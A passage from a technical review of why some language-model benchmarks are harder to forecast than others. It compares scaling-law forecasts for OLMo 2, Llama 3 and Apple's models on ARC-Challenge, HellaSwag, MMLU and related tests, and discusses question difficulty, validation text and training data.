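This explanation is well supported as an account of why accuracy is harder to forecast than loss. It is much less successful at explaining why some benchmarks are more predictable than others, because Schaeffer and colleagues saw similar deterioration on all twelve benchmarks. The number of wrong options doesn't explain the difference either. PIQA and Winogrande each have only one wrong option per question, but PIQA has one of the best forecasts and Winogrande has the worst link from loss to accuracy.

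The all-options loss that Bhagia and colleagues tried improved four of the eight forecasts but raised the MMLU error from 0.6 to 9.0 points. Accuracy followed this loss especially closely on ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, so wrong options probably explain much of the step 2 error on those two. The problem was in step 1, where the fitted curves underestimated the small models' performance in short runs and overestimated it in long ones. This systematic pattern suggests that the usual formula for loss has the wrong shape for the all-options loss.

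### Questions of mixed difficulty

A benchmark's accuracy is an average over questions that models learn to answer at different scales. *Item Response Scaling Laws* expresses this with a method from human testing:

Acc(C) = (1/n) · Σ σ(dⱼ · (θ(C) − zⱼ)), with θ(C) = a·log C + b

The sum runs over n questions, and σ is the standard S-curve. The model's ability is θ, which the researchers found rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Question j has difficulty zⱼ, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Its discrimination dⱼ determines how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises around that point.

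Even if every question follows a perfect S-curve, the average generally doesn't. Suppose 60% of a test's questions have difficulty 0 and the other 40% have difficulty 6, all with a discrimination of 1. Accuracy then rises as follows:

| Ability | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 0% | 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 30% |
| 2 | 88% | 2% | 54% |
| 4 | 98% | 12% | 64% |
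| 6 | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| 8 | 100% | 88% | 95% |

Accuracy rises quickly, slows down and then speeds up again, which no single sigmoid can reproduce. A forecaster whose small models had abilities of up to 3 would see accuracy leveling off near 60% and badly underestimate the larger models' accuracy.

This problem arises when the questions fall into separate clumps of difficulty, or when many of them are too hard for all the small models. A wide range of difficulty alone doesn't cause it. If difficulties follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the average is still almost exactly a sigmoid, only about 38% less steep, so a single link function works well.

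This may be why MMLU is predictable in ranked classification despite covering 57 subjects from school to professional level. Nobody has published a test of this explanation that compares the distribution of question difficulty with the forecast error for each of the eight benchmarks.

The formula also assumes that better models always do better on each question. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found groups of questions that break this assumption. They tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its questions into ten equal groups by how much probability the smaller models gave to the correct option. On the hardest questions, performance first got worse with scale and then improved. On the easiest, it improved, got worse and improved again. These opposite trends roughly canceled, so overall performance stayed flat until both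 groups were improving, then rose sharply.

One of the hard questions asks where heat doesn't flow from, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Models below about 3 × 10²² FLOPs gave the correct option, "cold to hot without external energy", an average probability of 18%. They gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct if the question omitted "doesn't". Wu and Lo conclude that small models overlook the negation. However, another wrong option, "cold to hot ever", also got 29%, which weakens this question as evidence for their conclusion.

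Some of the mirror-image pattern may also come from the sorting. Very weak models spread their probability evenly, and somewhat stronger ones may develop strong preferences that have little to do with the right answer. The sorting would then put questions where those preferences happen to be correct in the easy group and the others in the hard group. The two groups would move in opposite directions even if the questions were equally difficult. Wu and Lo's MMLU curve stays flat and then jumps, much as OLMo 2's did in the multiple-choice format, so symbol binding might also explain part of the jump.

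They used the pattern to make forecasts by fitting one polynomial to the easy third of the questions and another to the hard third, then averaging the two. This predicted the rise on MMLU and two BIG-bench tasks better than a single sigmoid did. But they chose the polynomials' degrees after seeing the shapes of the curves, which a developer with only small models couldn't do.

Xu and colleagues forecast more accurately when they grouped similar questions, which also supports the mixed-difficulty explanation. However, the improvement depended heavily on how they formed the groups.

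### Knowledge and reasoning

In Heineman and colleagues' forecasts for OLMo 2 13B, knowledge benchmarks appear at first sight to be predictable and reasoning benchmarks unpredictable. The first column of figures gives the relative error in forecasting each benchmark's usual score, such as accuracy, and the second gives the error in forecasting the task loss.

| Benchmark or group | Error in usual score | Error in task loss |
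|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 knowledge tasks | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Average of 6 math tasks | 46.0% | 5.0% |
| Average of 4 code tasks | 29.5% | 9.7% |
| TriviaQA | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 9.7% | 2.1% |
| AGIEval | 13.7% | 3.4% |
| MATH | 11.9% | 1.9% |
| GSM8K | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| MBPP | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| HumanEval | 9.2% | 7.9% |

Most of the gap disappears in the second column, where MATH has about the same error as ARC-Challenge, and MBPP, a programming test, has half that error. If reasoning itself scaled irregularly, the loss on the worked solutions should also be hard to forecast. The large errors in the first column probably come mainly from tests with written answers on which small models score close to zero.

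A percentage error in loss isn't equivalent to the same percentage error in accuracy, and even an accurate loss forecast must still be converted to accuracy in step 2. Using task loss lowered the error on 73% of the 30 benchmarks, but on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from a given passage, it raised the error from 7.6% to 27.8%. *Small-Scale Experiments* likewise concludes from earlier research that a well-chosen measure can reduce irregular scaling but can't eliminate it.

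The labels are no more useful within the eight OLMo 2 forecasts. MMLU and the two ARC tests all require school knowledge, yet one of them had the best forecast and the other two had the worst. HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa test everyday reasoning, and all three forecasts were good. The low error for the 19 knowledge tasks is also partly due to averaging, since the individual errors range from 0.2% to 13.7%.

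Knowledge and reasoning may still differ in how much they gain from scale. *AI Cartography* (2026), a statistical analysis of benchmark results, finds that scale strongly drives gains on knowledge-heavy benchmarks, even after allowing for general capability. Its results for reasoning are mixed, and it suggests that training models to follow instructions may slightly impair the kind of reasoning needed for the MuSR test. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) hypothesizes that knowledge and code scale differently, and looks for the best split of compute between parameters and training tokens for each. Such a difference wouldn't make either skill less predictable, as long as the forecaster fits separate constants for each benchmark.

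### Which explanation fits which benchmark

None of these explanations accounts for the failed forecast on ARC-Easy. The benchmark has more questions than PIQA, small models scored far above chance on it, and averaging out checkpoint noise did not change the error in its predicted loss. The forecast failed largely because the fitted loss floor was too high, and nobody has yet identified a property of the benchmark that could have been used to predict this.

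| Explanation | Benchmarks it accounts for | Benchmarks it doesn't account for |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint noise | HellaSwag, PIQA and MMLU (little noise, small errors); BoolQ and GSM8K (less noise, better loss forecasts) | ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy (averaging didn't help); CommonsenseQA (noisy loss, accurate link) |
| Number of questions | MMLU and HellaSwag; part of the OpenBookQA error | PIQA and Social IQa (fairly short, forecast well); ARC-Easy (longer, forecast badly) |
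| Distance from chance and answer format | GSM8K; MMLU in the multiple-choice format | MMLU in ranked classification (close to chance, forecast well); ARC-Easy (far above chance, forecast badly) |
| Wrong options | Much of the step 2 error on ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA | MMLU and HellaSwag (forecast well from the correct answer alone) |
| Mixed difficulty | Possibly the flat stretch and jump on MMLU in Wu and Lo's models | MMLU in ranked classification, unless its difficulties are evenly spread |
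| Knowledge or reasoning | GSM8K and MBPP, but only when forecasting the usual score | MMLU and ARC (similar knowledge, opposite results); MATH and MBPP when forecasting task loss |

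## Why a benchmark is predictable in one study and not in another

The ARC-Challenge forecast was the worst of the eight OLMo 2 forecasts, 10.4 points too low for the 7B model. But Apple's forecasts for the same benchmark missed by only 0.7 points on average, and Meta reported a close forecast for Llama 3. All three groups used the same science questions, so the questions alone can't explain the difference in error.

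### ARC-Challenge in three studies

Meta's Llama team describes its forecast in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The target was Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train on 15.6 trillion tokens. For step 1, the team trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOPs each. At each amount of compute, it estimated which model size gave the lowest validation loss. It then fitted a straight line from the compute of these compute-optimal models to their task loss on ARC-Challenge. (The line presumably uses the logarithm of compute, since a line in compute itself would soon predict a negative loss.)

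For step 2, the team fitted a sigmoid from task loss to accuracy and added the older Llama 2 models to the data. These models used a different tokenizer and mix of training text, but the largest used about a fiftieth of the target's compute, so the extrapolation distance was about 50, compared with about 3,800 in step 1. The team says the forecast "only slightly underestimates" the final accuracy but doesn't give the error in percentage points.

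| | Llama 3 405B | OLMo 2 7B | Apple's larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Task loss | Task loss | None |
| Loss or accuracy predicted from | Compute | Parameters and tokens | Compute |
| Link function | Sigmoid | Sigmoid | None |
| Largest compute in the fit | 10²² FLOPs (step 1), about 8 × 10²³ (step 2) | 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs | 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs |
| Target's tokens per parameter | 39 | 573 | 20 |
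| Miss on ARC-Challenge | Slightly too low | 10.4 points too low | 0.7 points on average |

Meta's forecast was easier in one respect than the length of its extrapolation suggests. The 405B model scores 96.9% on ARC-Challenge after further training, so the target was probably near the top of the sigmoid, where accuracy hardly responds to loss. On the OLMo 2 link between loss and accuracy, an error of 0.05 in the predicted loss shifts the predicted accuracy by about 5.6 points for a model with 62% accuracy, but by only about one point for a model with 96%.

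Some of the differences in the table have been tested on OLMo 2. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted task loss from compute alone, as Meta did, the error in the 7B model's predicted loss fell by about two thirds. That error would then have contributed only about 2 points to the accuracy error, compared with 4.7 from the link from loss to accuracy. The forecast would have missed by between 3 and 7 points, depending on whether the two errors partly canceled or added up. Switching to C4 loss cut the miss to 0.9 points, though partly because errors canceled. Meta's forecast succeeded with task loss, so the use of task loss can't fully explain the miss on OLMo 2.

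The number of tokens per parameter is another plausible cause. OLMo 2's small models had at most 200, so forecasting the 7B model's accuracy meant extrapolating this ratio as well as size. But the 13B model had only about 380 tokens per parameter, closer to the small models, and its ARC-Challenge forecast was slightly worse than the 7B model's.

Meta's use of much larger models in step 2 may matter more. The best of OLMo 2's small models scored about 40% on ARC-Challenge, so the upper half of the link between loss and accuracy was an assumption. No published experiment adds larger models to the OLMo 2 link to see whether the 4.7-point gap disappears. How the training text affects these forecasts is also untested. Meta doesn't name the answer format it used.

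### HellaSwag in three studies

HellaSwag had one of the most accurate forecasts for OLMo 2, but the largest errors among the four tasks that Gadre and colleagues forecast separately in their 104-model testbed.

| | 104-model testbed | OLMo 2 7B | Apple's larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | C4 validation loss | Task loss | None |
| Link function | Exponential | Sigmoid | None |
| Data for the link, or for the direct fit | 6 models | About 1,400 checkpoints of 16 models | Dozens of models |
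| Extrapolation distance | 24 for the link | 83 | At most 6.7 |
| Published error | 26% to 82% of the error rate | 1.4% of accuracy | 3.7% of accuracy |
| Error as a share of the error rate | 26% to 82% | About 6% | About 15% |

The different error measures exaggerate the contrast, but even when errors are measured as shares of the error rate, the worst testbed forecasts are off by about twelve times as much as the OLMo 2 forecast. Extrapolation distance can't explain this difference, because the OLMo 2 forecast extrapolated further.

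The choice of loss explains only part of the difference between studies. When C4 loss replaced task loss, the OLMo 2 forecast for HellaSwag missed by 3.7 points, about 20% of the error rate. That is three times the original miss but only a quarter the size of the worst misses in the testbed.

The rest probably comes from the link and the few models used to fit it. Apple's fitted curve for HellaSwag gives accuracies of about 36% and 55% at the compute of the two largest models in the testbed's fit, and within 3 points of chance for the other four. In a rough calculation, an exponential fitted to these accuracies and the testbed's RedPajama losses keeps getting steeper and predicts an error rate of about 5% for the 6.9B model. Apple's curve gives about 23% at the same compute. The relative error would be close to 80%, only because the exponential, unlike Apple's sigmoid, has no upper limit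 on accuracy.

This calculation mixes two studies with different training text, so it shows only that such a miss is possible. It also doesn't explain the RefinedWeb forecast, which improved sharply, probably by luck, when Gadre and colleagues removed the 1.4B model.

The data for the OLMo 2 link covered more of the sigmoid. The largest of the small models scored about 64% on HellaSwag, just past the midpoint, and the artificial point at perfect accuracy constrained the upper end.

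Even two studies with reasonably good forecasts disagree on which of the two benchmarks is easier to forecast. This table divides each forecast error by the rise in accuracy from the largest model in the fit to the largest target, using the 7B model as the largest target for OLMo 2.

| | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, two steps | 47% of the rise | 7% of the rise |
| Apple, direct law | 7% of the rise | 33% of the rise |

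Apple's errors are somewhat too low because they are averages that include smaller targets, but correcting for this is unlikely to change the order of the benchmarks. Its HellaSwag error came largely from the direct law's ceiling of 100%. But the OLMo 2 sigmoid for HellaSwag has a ceiling of 99%, so a ceiling that is too high doesn't increase every method's error equally.

### The same benchmark in two sets of models

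Whole forecasts differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one difference. Lourie and colleagues made a narrower comparison between the 104-model testbed and DataDecide, the public collection of models later used to train NeuNeu. Both include models trained on C4 and RefinedWeb, and they share ten benchmarks. To plot both sets of models on the same axes, the researchers measured the C4 loss of 200 DataDecide checkpoints. These checkpoints cover five model sizes from 20 million to 1 billion parameters, five training corpora and eight points in training.

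They single out three of the ten benchmarks:

| Benchmark | 104-model testbed | DataDecide |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Nonmonotonic | Clean improvement |
| BoolQ | Visible trend | No trend |
| MMLU | Improvement | Improvement, with a different shape and amount of noise |

BoolQ looks flat in DataDecide because those models span a narrower range of losses.

CommonsenseQA is harder to explain because the two projects tested it differently. The version in LLM Foundry, the testbed's evaluation software, has fewer answer options than the version in OLMES, which DataDecide used. Having fewer options raises the chance level and can also change whether the same model gets a question right. For example, a model that ranks the correct answer second of five gets the question wrong, but it would get it right if the shorter version left out the option it ranked first.

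The two projects also differ in architecture, prompts, the number of worked examples and sometimes the answer format. The corpora differ slightly too, because DataDecide took its versions of C4 and RefinedWeb from a later collection. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the setup can change a curve's shape, but we can't tell from it which part of the setup was responsible.

Results for Social IQa differ because the testbed's evaluation software had wrong answer labels, which its developers later fixed. When a model gets better at the task, its score against wrong labels could stay flat or even fall, and this wouldn't show how the benchmark scales with correct labels. In the OLMo 2 forecasts, which used OLMES, Social IQa was among the four best-predicted benchmarks.

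### How the validation text can reverse a comparison

Forecasters who use validation loss also have to choose which text to measure it on. Lourie and colleagues plotted the testbed's results once against loss on C4 and once against loss on code in 100 programming languages. They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, a mixed corpus that includes code.

On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation about a passage, the RedPajama models looked better when scores were plotted against C4 loss, because they reached a given score at a higher loss. The C4 models looked better when scores were plotted against loss on code. On HellaSwag, the two groups followed the same curve when plotted against C4 loss, but the C4 models appeared far ahead when plotted against loss on code.

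An example with invented numbers shows how the reversal can happen. Suppose two models both score 30% on CoQA. The one trained on C4 has a loss of 2.8 on C4 and 2.4 on code, and the one trained on RedPajama has a loss of 3.0 on C4 and 1.4 on code. When loss is measured on C4, the RedPajama model reaches 30% with the higher loss, so RedPajama seems to give more accuracy for the same loss. Measuring the same two models' loss on code reverses the comparison, because the C4 model then has the higher loss at the same 30% accuracy.

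A developer who trains every model on one corpus can avoid this reversal, because there is only one group of models to plot. The reversal matters when a forecaster fits a single link between loss and accuracy to models trained on different text, or uses validation loss to choose between training corpora. In both cases, some of the apparent difference in ability may only reflect how closely the validation text resembles each model's training text.

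### Extrapolation distance

The studies extrapolate over very different distances, so equal misses don't mean equally good forecasts.

| Target | Extrapolation distance | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, largest models | At most 6.7 | 0.7 points on average | 3.0 points on average |
| OLMo 2 7B | About 80 | 10.4 points | 1.2 points |
| OLMo 2 13B | About 200 | 11.1 points | 2.1 points |
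| OLMo 2 32B | About 590 | High | Under 3 points |
| Llama 3 405B | About 3,800 (50 for the link) | Slightly too low | Not published |

The OLMo 2 rows are the most useful because all three forecasts use the same 16 small models. The 32B model has about 25 times the parameters of the largest small model and about 23 times the training tokens. Bhagia and colleagues report that forecast errors were higher overall for the 32B model, but stayed within 3 points for HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa. They don't list MMLU with those three, although its forecasts were the most accurate for the two smaller targets.

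HellaSwag's forecast error grew slowly over this range, as expected if a small error in the curve widens with distance. ARC-Challenge's forecast, by contrast, was already more than 10 points off at a distance of 80, and increasing the distance to 200 added only 0.7 points. Most of that error therefore arose early in the extrapolation, and a shorter distance would have helped only if the target had been much closer to the small models.

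Apple's forecast error on ARC-Challenge might not stay low if the forecast extended to 80 times the compute of the largest fitted model. Krajewski and colleagues varied the cutoff between fitted and forecast models, but their largest run used about 4 × 10²² FLOPs, so testing that distance would mean fitting only models below about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. That would leave little more than a tenfold range of compute in which models score clearly above chance on ARC-Challenge.

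### Which benchmarks each study leaves out

Bhagia and colleagues dropped BoolQ and Winogrande before making their main forecasts because task loss and accuracy were noisier on those two. A developer could apply the same rule before training a target model, so it doesn't depend on hindsight. The omission also barely changed the results. With both benchmarks included, the 7B forecast would have been within 2 points on five of ten benchmarks instead of four of eight, and the average relative error would have been 5.8% instead of 5.9%. The omission mainly keeps Winogrande's link function, which was the weakest, out of the main results.

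The choice of which tasks to count could matter more. If Lourie and colleagues had counted only the 17 tasks that passed the testbed's filter, their success rate from the same curves could have been as high as 94% instead of 39%, since at most 16 of those tasks can be predictable. They don't report the actual rate for those 17.

Apple's main filter excluded models that scored close to chance, rather than whole benchmarks. This keeps a benchmark in the results but removes the part of its curve that is hardest to predict.

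Meta set out to forecast its flagship model's performance on benchmarks in general but reports the result only for ARC-Challenge, so we can't tell whether that forecast was typical or unusually good. This one published success is weaker evidence about a forecasting method than a set of eight forecasts that includes failures.

### What fixed training data does and doesn't guarantee

Several of these comparisons point to the training text as a source of disagreement. The most direct test comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, who changed one part of the training setup at a time and checked whether the curve from validation loss to task loss moved. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints and nine benchmarks, including HellaSwag, MMLU and both ARC tests. Their curve has the form

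L_task = K · (L_val − E_val)^κ + E_task

L_val is the validation loss, L_task is the task loss, and E_val and E_task are the lowest values these losses could reach with that training text. K and κ are fitted constants. If a change in the training setup doesn't change the curve, models trained with and without it will have the same task loss when their validation loss is the same.

Changing the training text moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer or the architecture had little effect, even when the researchers replaced Llama's transformer with Mamba, which processes text quite differently. Model size, the length of text a model reads at once, the learning rate and its schedule made almost no difference.

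These are the losses of four of their models after about 8 billion tokens of training. FineWeb-Edu is a corpus of educational web pages.

| Model | Training text | Average validation loss | HellaSwag | MMLU | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 417M | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 3.02 | 2.24 | 5.73 |
| Llama, 417M | C4 | 3.58 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 6.25 |
| Mamba, 421M | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.01 | 2.14 | 5.27 |
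| Mamba, 421M | C4 | 3.61 | 2.94 | 5.04 | 6.34 |

The two Llama models have the same average validation loss and almost the same loss on HellaSwag, but their MMLU losses differ by more than a factor of two. A link fitted on one corpus and applied to the other might therefore give acceptable forecasts for HellaSwag but fail completely for MMLU. Whether a benchmark looks predictable could depend on which corpora a study combines.

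The agreement between architectures is close but not always close enough for forecasting. On FineWeb-Edu, the Llama model's ARC-Easy loss is about 9% higher than the Mamba model's, although its average validation loss is slightly lower. For OLMo 2 7B, a 7% error in the ARC-Challenge loss led to an error of more than 5 points in predicted accuracy. Some public models trained on FineWeb-Edu also did not fit the curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues think this may be because those models connect their input and output layers differently.

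Their experiments also cover only task loss and leave out the conversion to accuracy, which is the less regular part of the forecast. The Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu never scored above chance on ARC-Challenge, even though their loss on it followed the curve well.

*Small-Scale Experiments* compares two architectures that differ in where they place the layers that rescale signals inside the network. The researchers trained models with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, trying between 128 and 512 combinations of settings for each architecture. On ARC-Easy and a few other tasks, the relationship between accuracy and loss followed the same trend for both architectures. The researchers conclude that loss fully captures capability as long as the training data stays fixed.

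That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The check covers small models, and only on tasks where they already show some ability. Xu and colleagues found an exception on GSM8K, where models with equal loss scored differently depending on their learning-rate schedule.

Fixed data puts all the models on one curve, but accuracy can still be hard to forecast if that curve is flat, noisy or nonmonotonic. The ARC-Challenge forecast for OLMo 2 failed even though the small models were trained on the same mix of text as the target models. Meta's forecast succeeded despite using Llama 2 models, which were trained on different text, to help fit the link from loss to accuracy. This may be because the link from task loss to accuracy carries over between corpora better than the link from validation loss does, but a single benchmark is weak evidence for that.

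Developers also change the training text on purpose, often near the end of a run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports an experiment that added the training questions of GSM8K and MATH at this stage. The 8B model improved by 24.0% on held-out GSM8K questions and by 6.4% on MATH, while the 405B model barely improved. The team left such data out of the final models. If it had fitted a forecast to small models trained on the extra questions, their raised GSM8K scores would have led it to underestimate the benefit of further scale.
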